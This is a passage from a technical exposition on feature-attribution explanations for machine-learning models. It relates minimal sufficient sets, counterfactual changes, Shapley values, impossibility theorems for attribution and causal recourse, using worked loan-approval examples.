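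A minimal change is a set of features that may take any values, while a minimal counterfactual is an input with particular values. Albini and colleagues test a counterfactual by restoring features to their original values, so the test considers only two values for each feature. In the loan example, where the lender refuses applicants whose score 4a + b is above 2, the straight-line counterfactual lowers both features slightly, and both changes are needed for approval. It is a minimal counterfactual, but {a, b} isn't a minimal change, because a larger cut to either feature alone would be enough. The minimal changes are {a} and {b}, and the only minimal sufficient set is {a, b}.

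If C is a minimal set of features whose change can flip the decision, then any input that flips it by changing only features in C is a minimal counterfactual. Restoring any of the changed features would leave changes in only a smaller part of C, which cannot flip the decision.

In the five-feature example, F = x₁ ∧ (x₂ ∨ (x₃ ∧ x₄)) and the input has every feature at 1. Testing whether a set of features is sufficient against the all-zeros reference point gives the same answer as testing it against the whole input space. Lowering a feature from 1 to 0 can never raise F, so if F stays at 1 when every feature outside the set is 0, it stays at 1 whatever values those features take.

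### The hitting-set duality

A hitting set of a family of sets shares at least one member with every set in the family. Ignatiev and colleagues proved that the minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal changes, and vice versa. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) states both directions. The published proof translates both kinds of explanation into a problem that Raymond Reiter solved in 1987 for diagnosing faulty systems, but there is also a short direct proof.

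A set of features is sufficient if and only if it hits every minimal change, meaning that it shares at least one feature with each. To see why, suppose S is sufficient and changing only the features in C can flip the decision. If S and C had no feature in common, this flip would leave S at its original values, which contradicts the sufficiency of S. Now suppose S isn't sufficient. Then some input has the same values for S but a different decision. The features that differ all lie outside S, and they contain a minimal change, which S doesn't hit. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the minimal changes.

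The other direction follows from taking complements. Changing the features in C can flip the decision if and only if the features outside C are not sufficient, which means that they contain no minimal sufficient set. Equivalently, C contains at least one feature from every minimal sufficient set.

In the five-feature example, the minimal changes are {1}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}. A hitting set must contain feature 1 and either feature 2, which hits both remaining sets, or features 3 and 4. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4}. The minimal hitting sets of these two sets are the original minimal changes, because feature 1 hits both, and a hitting set without feature 1 needs feature 2 and either 3 or 4.

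Changing a single feature can therefore flip the decision if and only if that feature belongs to every minimal sufficient set, as feature 1 does. A feature that belongs to no minimal sufficient set, such as feature 5, also belongs to no minimal change. Researchers call such a feature irrelevant to the decision and every other feature relevant.

The theorem also helps check explanations by hand. Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a decision tree that predicts whether a user will read or skip an item. For a short item in a new thread by a known author, they give {length, thread} as the only minimal sufficient set. But {length, author} is also one, because under their rules the user reads short follow-ups by known authors. If {length, thread} were the only minimal sufficient set, changing the thread alone would flip the prediction, and it doesn't. The minimal changes that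 flip it are {length} and {thread, author}.

The duality applies to changes that lead to any other decision. If a model has more than two outcomes and a person wants a particular one, the minimal changes that lead to it need not be hitting sets of the minimal sufficient sets.

Ignatiev and colleagues used the duality to find all the minimal sufficient sets and minimal changes for boosted-tree models on six datasets. The average number of minimal sufficient sets per input ranged from 1.8 on the Lending data to 59.2 on the German credit data. The corresponding averages for minimal changes were 2.0 and 66.8. Finding them all took between 0.1 and 16.9 seconds per input on average. Minimal sufficient sets tended to contain more features than minimal changes.

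A separate test on 100 images compared small minimal changes with SHAP, using a model that distinguishes real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. The 100 smallest changes for an image involved about 60 of its 784 pixels on average. Of the same number of pixels with the largest SHAP values, about 40% were also in those changes, compared with about 8% for a random choice. The two explanations are therefore related, but most of the pixels differ.

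### What the Shapley value cannot distinguish

The minimal sufficient sets and the minimal changes each determine the yes-or-no game in which a set of features has value 1 if it is sufficient and 0 otherwise. A set is sufficient exactly when it contains a minimal sufficient set or, equivalently, shares a feature with every minimal change. Anyone who knows either family of sets can therefore calculate the game's Shapley values. Knowing the Shapley values isn't enough to recover either family, even with only two features.

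Suppose an applicant has two warning signs. One lender refuses only people with both signs, and another refuses anyone with at least one. The applicant is the input (1, 1), the reference point is (0, 0), and both lenders refuse the applicant.

| Refusal rule | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal changes | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign 1 and sign 2 | {1, 2} | {1}, {2} | ½, ½ |
| Sign 1 or sign 2 | {1}, {2} | {1, 2} | ½, ½ |

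The first lender grants the loan if the applicant removes either sign, while the second requires removing both, yet the Shapley values are the same. Fernández-Loría and colleagues had noticed this ambiguity, and *Explanation of Pseudo-Boolean Functions using Cooperative Game Theory and Prime Implicants* (Labreuche, 2022) made it the starting point for a different kind of score. Any attribution that treats interchangeable features equally and adds up to 1 has the same problem, because it must give ½ to each feature under both rules.

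Writing out the Shapley value for two features shows what it averages:

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\bigr]$$

The first bracket is 1 if feature 1 is sufficient alone. The second is 1 if the decision depends on feature 1 when feature 2 is present. Under the "and" rule the brackets are 0 and 1, and under the "or" rule they are 1 and 0. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) applies the same idea to groups of features, treating a set and its complement as the two players. It proves that searching for a set that scores well on sufficiency and necessity, weighted equally, means maximising a lower bound on that set's Shapley value.

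With more features, the ambiguity comes from a general property of cooperative games. The dual of a game v is

$$v^*(S)=v(D)-v(D\setminus S)$$

where D is again the set of all features. When feature i joins a set S in the dual game, it adds v(D∖S) − v(D∖(S∪{i})). In the original game, this is what it adds when it joins after the features that have not yet arrived, as it would if the order were reversed. The Shapley value averages over every order, and reversing every order gives the same collection of orders again. A game and its dual therefore have the same Shapley values.

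In the dual of the sufficiency game, a set has value 1 if it can flip the decision. The Shapley values are thus the same whether one divides credit for keeping the decision or for changing it. Two models whose minimal sufficient sets and minimal changes are swapped also have the same Shapley values, so swapping "and" with "or" in the five-feature rule doesn't alter them. Under the original rule, changing x₁ alone flips the decision. Under the swapped rule, x₁ ∨ (x₂ ∧ (x₃ ∨ x₄)), x₁ must change together with x₂, or with both x₃ and x₄. Someone who knows only the attributions can't tell whether changing x₁ alone is enough.

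### Calculating Shapley values from explanations

Since the sets determine the game, a program can also calculate Shapley values by finding explanations instead of averaging over reference points. *Building a Bridge Between the Shapley Value, Prime Implicants and Counterfactual Explanations* (Willot, 2026) examines when this is possible. Its theoretical analysis tracks how many explanations remain as a program lists them, along with the Shapley value and its upper and lower bounds.

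Shapley values can be bounded before every explanation has been found, because each explanation determines whether many sets are sufficient. If S is sufficient, so is every larger set containing S. If changing the features in C can flip the decision, no set that shares no feature with C is sufficient. Each feature's lowest and highest possible Shapley values then come from considering every way to classify the remaining sets in which adding a feature never makes a sufficient set insufficient.

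The five-feature example is small enough to do this by hand. Without the irrelevant x₅, there are 16 sets of features. Suppose a program first finds that {1, 2} is sufficient and that {1} can flip the decision. The four sets that contain both 1 and 2 then have value 1, and the eight that lack 1 have value 0, so only four sets still have unknown values.

| Explanations found | Unknown sets | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
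|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} sufficient, {1} flips | 4 | ½ to 1 | 0 to ½ | 0 to 1/6 | 0 to 1/6 |
| Also {2, 3} flips | 2 | ½ to ⅔ | 1/6 to ½ | 0 to 1/6 | 0 to 1/12 |
| Also {2, 4} flips | 1 | ½ to 7/12 | ¼ to ½ | 0 to 1/12 | 0 to 1/12 |
| Also {1, 3, 4} sufficient | 0 | 7/12 | ¼ | 1/12 | 1/12 |

Two explanations are enough to establish that x₁ scores at least as high as x₂, although neither value is known. A program that only ranks features could therefore sometimes stop before finding every explanation. This would save a good deal of work on the German credit data, where the average applicant had more than a hundred explanations of the two kinds combined.

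### Scores built from the sets

Another approach is to score features directly from the sets. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* describes a lender who approves applicants who are over 20 and borrowing for education, have a credit score above 700, or have more than 50,000 in the bank. A 30-year-old who meets all three conditions has three minimal sufficient sets: {age, purpose}, {credit score} and {bank balance}. Someone who sees only the first set can't tell whether credit score mattered, but a complete list can be too long to read.

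The paper therefore combines the sets into one number per feature. Two of its scores are the Holler–Packel and Deegan–Packel indices, neither scaled to a fixed total. The third, the responsibility index, is one over the size of the smallest set that contains the feature, or zero if no set does. It comes from a measure of causal responsibility that Chockler and Halpern proposed in 2004. In the loan example, credit score and bank balance each have a responsibility of 1, while age and purpose each have ½.

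Unlike the Shapley value, these scores depend on which family of sets they use. The table gives them for the five-feature example.

| Score | Sets used | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | Either | 7/12 | 3/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 0 |
| Holler–Packel | Sufficient sets | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Holler–Packel | Changes | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Deegan–Packel | Sufficient sets | 5/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
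| Deegan–Packel | Changes | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Responsibility | Sufficient sets | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Responsibility | Changes | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Responsibility calculated from minimal changes has the most direct meaning for someone who wants a different decision. A score of 1 means that changing the feature alone can be enough, and ½ means that at least one other feature must change too. Responsibility also distinguishes the two lenders in the earlier example, giving each warning sign 1 under the "and" rule and ½ under the "or" rule. But a score of ½ doesn't identify the other feature. For example, x₃ and x₄ both score ½, but changing only those two leaves the decision unchanged, because each must change together with x₂.

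For the approved borrower, the sufficient sets and the minimal counterfactuals are quite different. A good credit score is sufficient for approval, but the borrower would still get the loan without it if the other features stayed the same. By the duality, the minimal changes that would lose them the loan are {age, credit score, bank balance} and {purpose, credit score, bank balance}. Every feature belongs to at least one of these three-feature changes, so each has a responsibility of ⅓.

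Labreuche derived the same formula as the responsibility index from properties that a score for sufficiency should have. A feature in no minimal sufficient set should get 0, and one that is sufficient alone should get 1. A feature that belongs to every minimal sufficient set should score at least as high as any other. Feature A should score at least as high as feature B if, for each minimal sufficient set containing B, A belongs to one that is no larger. The scores need not add up to a fixed total. Under the "or" rule, both features get 1, for a total of 2.

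He extends the idea to graded scores by giving each feature the largest share it would receive in any group that contains it. In an example with three features and a joint value of 5, the features receive 3, 2 and 2. These scores add up to 7, so they can't be read as parts of the model's output, whereas SHAP values can because they satisfy efficiency.

*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* characterises each of its three indices as the only score with a particular set of properties. The paper states that the Shapley value does not aggregate minimal sufficient sets. The Shapley value can be calculated from those sets, as in the previous table, so it differs from the three indices in its properties. For example, it lacks minimal monotonicity, which the Holler–Packel and Deegan–Packel indices satisfy. If {1, 2} is the only minimal sufficient set, feature 1 has a Shapley value of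 ½. Adding {3} as another minimal sufficient set lowers feature 1's value to 1/6, because feature 3 now often secures the decision first.

### Sufficiency as a probability

Strict sufficiency treats a set that keeps the decision for 99% of inputs like one that keeps it for none. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, replace the yes-or-no condition with a probability. The probability of sufficiency of a condition c for an outcome y is the chance of getting that outcome when the condition holds:

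$$PS(c,y)=P\bigl(F(z)=y\mid c(z)=1\bigr)$$

The user chooses the distribution of the input z. If the condition is that the features in S keep their original values, strict sufficiency corresponds to a probability of 1, provided the distribution can produce every input.

Watson and colleagues prove that, for models with a yes-or-no output, SHAP's value function v(S) already measures the probability that a set of features S is sufficient for the outcome. This is the probability that the outcome stays the same when the features in S keep their values and the others are drawn from the reference distribution. A feature's Shapley value is then the average amount by which adding it to a set raises the probability of sufficiency.

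For the five-feature rule, suppose that each feature that isn't held fixed is equally likely to be 0 or 1. With x₁ held at 1, the decision stays at 1 with probability 5/8. Also holding x₃ or x₄ fixed raises this to 3/4, and holding x₂ instead raises it to 1. Watson and colleagues' algorithm, LENS, searches for the smallest or most preferred sets that reach a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.6, the only minimal set is {1}. At 0.7, the minimal sets are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 4}. At 1, they are the strictly sufficient sets, {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4}. Lowering the threshold can shorten the explanation, but it allows more exceptions.

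LENS also reports a probability of necessity, the share of inputs with outcome y that meet the condition. Watson and colleagues compare the probability of sufficiency to precision and the probability of necessity to recall. In the example, setting both x₁ and x₂ to 1 guarantees the outcome and covers four of the five inputs that receive it. The remaining input has x₁, x₃ and x₄ at 1 and x₂ at 0. Watson and colleagues prefer to report the sets themselves because a Shapley value averages over all sets, including many that are far from sufficient.

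### Credit for irrelevant features

That averaging is also the basis of the most severe criticism of SHAP from logic-based researchers. Marques-Silva and Huang, in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, argue that Shapley values can give more importance to features that are irrelevant to a prediction than to relevant ones. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, restate the argument with a two-feature model:

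| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −½ |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The output at the input (1, 1) is 1, and changing x₂ has no effect as long as x₁ stays at 1. The only minimal sufficient set and the only minimal change are both {1}, so x₂ is irrelevant.

With all four inputs as equally likely reference points, SHAP's average output is 3/4 when neither feature is present, 1 with x₁ alone, 5/4 with x₂ alone and 1 with both. The attributions are therefore

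$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac34\right)+\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac54\right)=0,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\left(\tfrac54-\tfrac34\right)+\tfrac12(1-1)=\tfrac14$$

The irrelevant feature, x₂, receives all the attribution, and the relevant one, x₁, receives none. Splitting the calculation by reference point, as Merrick and Taly do, shows why x₁ gets zero. It gets ½ from the comparison with (0, 0), −½ from the comparison with (0, 1), and nothing from the other two. These attributions cancel, as those of the hour of the day nearly did in the bicycle-rental model. x₂ gets its credit from the comparison with (0, 0), because it strongly affects the output when x₁ is 0.

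Létoffé and colleagues also describe a three-feature classifier in which the only relevant feature gets an attribution of 0 and the irrelevant ones get about 0.08 and −0.5. In response to the objection that such classifiers use arbitrary numbers as class labels, they give examples with real-valued inputs and outputs, including one in which a small change to the input can only cause a proportionately small change in the output. They conclude that researchers should reassess the most significant findings that rest on SHAP. Because Marques-Silva and his colleagues choose the outputs in these models to make the attributions fail, the examples prove that failure is possible in many types of model, but not that it is common in trained ones.

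Using the decision instead of the score solves the problem in the two-feature example. If the game's value depends only on whether the output is still 1, the attributions become ½ for x₁ and 0 for x₂. But this doesn't work in general. For the rule "x₁ or not x₂", again with the input (1, 1) and four equally likely reference points, the attributions are 3/8 for x₁ and −1/8 for x₂, even though x₁ = 1 guarantees the decision and x₂ is irrelevant.

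One could defend the −1/8 as informative, because x₂ being 1 makes the decision less likely when x₁ is unknown. This defence depends on what importance means. SHAP explains how the output came to differ from an average, and a feature can contribute to that difference without being able to change the decision for this input. Létoffé and colleagues define a score as misleading if it gives a relevant feature zero or an irrelevant feature a nonzero value. A reader who wants to know what would change the decision has good reason to accept that definition, but Shapley's properties don't require it. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity can't establish rigour when they quote a published defence based instead on SHAP's contributions to discoveries in science and business and on the more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee's paper by May 2025.

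### Changing the game

Marques-Silva and his colleagues do not reject the Shapley value itself. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) distinguishes the choice of game from the choice of rule for dividing its total. The indices based on minimal sets use a different rule. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) keeps Shapley's rule but replaces the game based on average output with the yes-or-no sufficiency game.

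The new game gives an irrelevant feature a score of 0. If adding an irrelevant feature i made a set sufficient, the enlarged set would contain a minimal sufficient set. That minimal set couldn't include i, so the original set would already have been sufficient. A relevant feature scores more than 0 because it completes at least one minimal sufficient set, and adding it never makes a sufficient set insufficient. In the two-feature example, x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. Renaming the outputs doesn't change the scores as long as no other output shares the original output's name, so the method also works for unordered categories.

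The sufficiency game's ambiguity between "and" and "or" remains after the repair, because each warning sign still gets ½ from each lender.

Its notion of relevance can also hide useful information. Suppose that in the loan example b cannot fall below 3. Lowering b alone then cannot bring the score down to 2, and keeping a at 0 guarantees refusal. {a} is the only minimal sufficient set, and b gets 0 in the repaired game. Yet lowering b from 5 to 3 would shrink the necessary reduction in a from 0.75 to 0.25. If the applicant has difficulty changing a, lowering b could make the loan attainable, even though b counts as irrelevant.

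Applying the repair to a complex model by checking sufficiency against every possible input is usually too slow. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game – Rekindled*, use a sample of inputs instead. Their program, nuSHAP, counts a set of features as sufficient if no sampled input has the same values for those features but a different decision. It then estimates the Shapley values from random arrival orders. The paper acknowledges that these explanations are accurate for the sample but may not be for the model. With many features and a small sample, a set can pass simply because no sampled input shares its values.

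They compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on ten tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digits, using a measure of overlap between the top five features that runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the first three. Average overlap was 0.84 on the iris data, where a high score is easier to reach because there are only four features, and about 0.7 on another small dataset, but at most 0.37 on the Adult census data and 0.00 on the digits. These results are more varied than their conclusion that there is essentially no correlation between the two rankings. The low scores show that changing the game can change the ranking almost completely, but not which ranking is better, because the comparison has no independent measure of importance.

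## Proofs and examples of divergence

When two rankings disagree, deciding which is better requires a task to judge them by. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) chose the task of working out how a model's output would change if one feature of an input changed, which people often use attributions for. They proved that for a family of methods that includes SHAP, a user who sees only the attributions may do no better than guessing at this task.

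### Why attributions cannot guarantee the effect of a change

The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete (another word for efficient) and linear. Linear here means that when a model is additive, with score f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + ⋯, feature j gets the attribution it would receive if fⱼ were the whole model. SHAP meets this condition because Shapley values are linear and assign zero to null players. Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a straight path from a reference point to the input, is also complete and linear under mild conditions.

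For any behaviour the user wants to detect near the input, the class of possible models must include models that behave that way there and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks compute piecewise linear functions, so networks of moderate size meet this condition. Some reference points must also lie outside the neighbourhood that interests the user.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's task as a hypothesis test. Suppose the null hypothesis is that raising a feature raises the score near x, and the alternative is that it lowers the score. The user looks at the attributions and rejects the null hypothesis with some probability. Specificity is the lowest probability of correctly keeping the null hypothesis among all models for which it is true. Sensitivity is the lowest probability of correctly rejecting it among all models for which the alternative is true. A perfect test scores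 1 on both. Someone who ignores the attributions and rejects with a fixed probability p has a specificity of 1 − p and a sensitivity of p. No test based on complete and linear attributions can beat that total:

$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

Two models with the same attribution and opposite behaviour are enough to prove this. Because the attributions are the same, the user must reject with the same probability p for both models, so specificity is at most 1 − p and sensitivity is at most p.

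Such models are easy to build with one feature, because completeness alone sets the attribution to f(x) minus the average reference score. Suppose the input is 0, the user cares about changes of up to 1 in either direction, and the only reference point is 2. Each model below is linear between the values shown.

| Model | f(−1) | f(0) | f(1) | f(2) | Attribution, f(0) − f(2) | Near the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
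| A | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | Rises |
| B | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | Falls |
| C | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | Rises |

The feature has the same attribution in models A and B, but raising it has opposite effects on their scores. Models A and C are identical near the input, but their attributions have opposite signs. The general proof also fixes the model near the input and adjusts it farther away. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution φ, setting the slope between 1 and 2 to f(0) − φ − f(1) gives the reference point the required score, f(0) − φ. With many reference points, one chooses the slope so that their average score is f(0) − φ. With several features, linearity allows the same construction in a model where the other features contribute nothing.

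The corollary for recourse compares a model's average score when a feature rises by up to δ with its average score when the feature falls by up to δ. Models A and B show that the attribution doesn't determine which average is higher. It also doesn't determine whether the model responds to the feature at all, since a model that stays at 0 between −1 and 1 and then falls to −1 at the reference point also has an attribution of 1. On these grounds, Bilodeau and colleagues criticise a study of cancer trials for taking Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

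### How often the failure occurs

Specificity and sensitivity measure the worst case, so a single pair of awkward models is enough to prove the theorem. To show that the problem isn't confined to such pairs, Bilodeau and colleagues examined simple models of the form axⁿ − x, where n is at least 2 and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They compared the sign of the attribution with the sign of the slope at x = 1. They conclude that the signs disagree for between a quarter and a half of the models when the nth powers of the reference points average between ½ and 1. The proof also needs the reference points themselves to average zero, a condition missing from the published statement. Without it, the signs can agree almost always.

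They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 inputs per network, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether raising it gave a higher average output than lowering it. Predictions based on SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Methods that examine the model only near the input, such as by measuring its slope there, did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, every method was comparable to guessing.

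This failure probably comes partly from the prediction rule. Bilodeau and colleagues predicted that raising a feature would raise the output if its attribution exceeded a cutoff. For a linear model, the attribution is the feature's weight times its difference from the reference average, so it has the opposite sign from the weight whenever the feature is below that average. If features are spread evenly around the average, the rule would be right only about half the time, even though dividing each attribution by that difference would recover the weight exactly. This may also explain why Integrated Gradients did better when the reference point had every feature at its minimum, since no feature can then be below the reference.

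Bilodeau and colleagues state that all methods recover the behaviour of linear models exactly. The earlier loan example shows an exception, because a feature at its reference value gets an attribution of zero whatever its weight. The theorem also does not cover a feature with only two possible values, since there are no values between them where the model's behaviour could be changed. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional Shapley values but did not prove one.

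Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the question precisely and then querying the model. A user who wants to know whether a small change in a feature affects the score can compute the score at many nearby inputs. If the score can't change faster than a known rate, enough random queries will detect any effect above a chosen size with a probability as close to 1 as the user wants, without false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten pixels where an X-ray might carry a watermark, they estimate that roughly 20,000 queries would have a better than 90% chance of detecting a change of more than 1% in the output. A search for counterfactuals also queries the model repeatedly, but it looks for a change in the decision.

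### Whether CF-SHAP avoids the theorem

The theorem doesn't apply to CF-SHAP. It covers methods whose reference points don't depend on the model, but CF-SHAP's reference set changes with the model, so CF-SHAP also isn't linear in the required sense. The answer for CF-SHAP therefore has to come from the definitions.

Its conclusion still holds because the final step of the proof needs only two models with the same explanation and opposite behaviour. Suppose a lender refuses scores above 2, and an applicant with a feature value of 0 has a score of 5. Lowering the feature has no effect. In the first model, raising the feature steadily lowers the score, which reaches 2 at a feature value of 3. In the second, the score rises to 6 at a value of 1, then falls to 2 at a value of 3. The nearest counterfactual is at 3 in both models, and CF-SHAP gives the feature an attribution of 3 with a sign of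 +1. A small increase would help the applicant under the first model but hurt them under the second.

In this example, CF-SHAP indicates that a large enough increase leads to approval, but this information comes from the sign, which is a property of the counterfactual.

### Advice that has to jump

*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that no attribution method can, for every model, both point people towards changes that work and give almost the same advice to people in almost the same position.

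Recourse sensitivity is defined by reading an attribution as a direction in which to change the input. A positive number means raising the feature and a negative number means lowering it. If a person can change their features by a total distance of at most δ, a method is recourse sensitive when its attribution points towards a satisfactory result whenever one is within that distance. Any such direction is acceptable, and the length of the attribution doesn't matter. If no satisfactory result is within reach, the attribution can be anything. The definition also allows researchers to exclude changes that a person can't make, such as becoming younger. A method is robust if its attributions are continuous, so that a small enough change in the input can cause only a small change in the attribution.

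Suppose a lender offers unsecured loans of up to £7,000 and secured loans of at least £13,000, and refuses requests for amounts in between. Applicants can change their request by up to £4,000, and the sign of the attribution should show whether to ask for more or less. Someone who asked for £8,000 can succeed only by asking for less, so their attribution must be negative. Someone who asked for £12,000 can succeed only by asking for more, so theirs must be positive. A continuous attribution that is negative at £8,000 and positive at £12,000 must be zero somewhere in between. An applicant at that point could get a loan by changing their request, but an attribution of zero doesn't show which way to change it. So no continuous attribution can work for all of these applicants.

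The theorem extends this argument to many goals a person might have for a model's output, including a different decision, a fixed rise in the score or a percentage change. For each goal, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and continuous. The conflict arises even for the function x² if the person wants to increase it by a set amount. SmoothGrad, which averages a model's slopes around the input, gives an attribution of 2x. This points the right way everywhere except at x = 0, where moving either way would help but the attribution is zero. SHAP does worse, because its attribution is x² minus the average of x² over the reference data, which is the same at −1 and 1. A person who can move by at most 2 and needs an increase of 1 must go left from −1 and right from 1, so SHAP cannot point the right way at both.

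Fokkema and colleagues also tested a program that accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. For one rejected picture with almost no contrast, darkening the background would have helped. Yet SHAP, the slope-based methods and two versions of LIME, which fits a simple model around the input, all gave a flat attribution map. Changing the picture in the direction of that map would not have changed the output.

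### When the conflict arises, and ways round it

Fokkema and colleagues describe exactly when a continuous, recourse-sensitive attribution exists for a single feature. It must be possible to place everyone who is already satisfied, or who can become so, in one of three groups: people told to lower the feature, people told to raise it, and people told to leave it unchanged. The advice must work for each person. The lowering and raising groups must be separated, meaning that neither contains a point that the other approaches arbitrarily closely. The group told to leave the feature unchanged also must not come arbitrarily close to any point in the other two groups.

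Applied to the loan requests, this condition gives a result that depends on how far applicants can move.

| Largest possible change | Refused applicants who can succeed by asking for less | Refused applicants who can succeed by asking for more | Continuous attribution possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| £2,000 | Those at £9,000 or below | Those at £11,000 or above | Yes |
| £4,000 | Those at £11,000 or below | Those at £9,000 or above | No |
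| £6,000 | All | All | Yes |

If applicants can change their request by at most £2,000, those asking for between £9,000 and £11,000 can't get a loan, so the attribution can pass through zero in that range. If the limit is £6,000, the attribution can indicate a smaller request for every refused applicant. The conflict arises at limits in between, where everyone can succeed but no single direction works for all. If people have several features and can change only one of them, the same condition applies, with a lowering group and a raising group for each feature and all the groups separated from one another.

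Linear models avoid the problem when the aim is a particular decision and there are no other constraints. More generally, the nearest counterfactual moves continuously as the input changes if the score is continuous and the set of approved inputs is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its members. The nearest approved input under straight-line distance is then always unique. The lender's approved loan sizes aren't convex, because the line from £7,000 to £13,000 passes through amounts the lender refuses. Fokkema and colleagues note that adding one quadratic feature to a linear model can bring the conflict back. An explanation in terms of transformed features may avoid the conflict if the model is linear in those features.

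Another solution is to accept the jumps. When the aim is a particular decision, inputs with more than one nearest counterfactual are rare in the sense that they occupy no area or volume, but many people can be close to one. At £9,990, the nearest counterfactual is £2,990 lower, while at £10,010 it is £2,990 higher. Fokkema and colleagues would put workable advice before continuity, and they suggest giving people a set of directions instead of one. Applicants between £9,000 and £11,000 would then see both options. The second option would still appear suddenly at £9,000, but the first would remain, so the change would be milder than a reversal.

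CF-SHAP can't avoid this theorem by changing its reference set, because the theorem allows attributions to depend on the model and the input in any way. CF-SHAP attributions can also jump between nearly identical inputs. Suppose the risk score is the smaller of a and b, and the lender refuses scores above zero. For the applicant (1, 1.01), the nearest counterfactual lowers a to zero, and CF-SHAP gives (1, 0). For the applicant (1.01, 1), it lowers b to zero, and CF-SHAP gives (0, 1). Ordinary SHAP with a fixed, finite reference set has no such jump when the score is continuous, because it only adds and subtracts scores.

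Averaging over several counterfactuals can also remove the direction. If CF-SHAP used both £7,000 and £13,000 as reference points for a request of £10,000, their average would equal the request, so the sign would be zero even though the applicant could succeed by requesting either amount.

### Features that affect one another

In the examples so far, changing one feature has left the others unchanged. In practice, someone who earns more will often save more too. Suppose a lender's score is income plus savings, each measured relative to the average applicant, and the lender approves scores of at least zero. An applicant with an income of −2 and savings of −1 has a score of −3. To be approved, they must raise their income by 3 if their savings stay fixed, but only by 2 if their savings rise by half as much as their income, because savings then add the remaining 1.

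Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, make the same point with a formula that adds salary to five times the bank balance and requires a total of $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 is $25,000 short. A counterfactual that leaves the balance unchanged raises the salary to $100,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, which is enough to close the gap.

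To calculate such effects, Karimi and colleagues use a structural causal model, a set of equations that gives each feature in terms of its causes and unobserved factors. They first work out a person's unobserved factors from their current features. They then replace the equation for the feature the person changes with its new value, an intervention written, for example, as do(income = 0), and recalculate every feature that depends on that feature. The best recommendation is the set of interventions that requires the least effort to reach the desired decision.

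They prove that following a standard counterfactual produces exactly the input it describes only if the changed features don't affect any others. They present this as the condition for guaranteed recourse, but an applicant may still succeed when it fails. In the income example, a rise of 3 would raise the score by 4.5, so the applicant would get the loan but do more than necessary.

Downstream effects can also work against the person. If savings fell by half of any rise in income, perhaps because the better-paid job was in a more expensive city, income would have to rise by 6. In an example from Karimi and colleagues, a counterfactual may recommend that farmers plant rice on higher ground, but the lower temperature there may cancel the predicted gain in yield.

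A recommendation is therefore only as reliable as the causal model behind it. If the lender tells the applicant to raise their income by 2, but savings rise by only a quarter as much, the score rises by 2.5 and the lender refuses them again. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) warns of such failures and proposes methods for when causal knowledge is limited. One estimates the effect of an intervention on people similar to the applicant instead of on the applicant alone.

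### Causal Shapley values

Shapley values can also take account of effects between features, through the way the game fills in absent ones. With X as a random applicant, three versions are

$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\quad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=E\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr],\quad v_{\text{causal}}(S)=E\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]$$

SHAP usually uses the game that Sarpong and Commey call interventional, but the intervention is on the model's inputs, so changing one feature has no effect on the others. The conditional game uses the present features to infer the absent ones. The causal game sets the present features by intervention and includes their effects on the absent ones.

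Consider the applicant with an income of −2 and savings of −1, and suppose past applicants' savings were always half their income on this scale.

| Version | v(income) | v(savings) | v(both) | Attribution to income | Attribution to savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | −2 | −1 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Conditional | −3 | −3 | −3 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Causal | −3 | −1 | −3 | −2.5 | −0.5 |

The conditional version treats the two features alike because each gives information about the other. Low savings suggest a low income, even though reducing someone's savings wouldn't reduce their income. The causal version removes this inference from savings to income but keeps the effect of income on savings.

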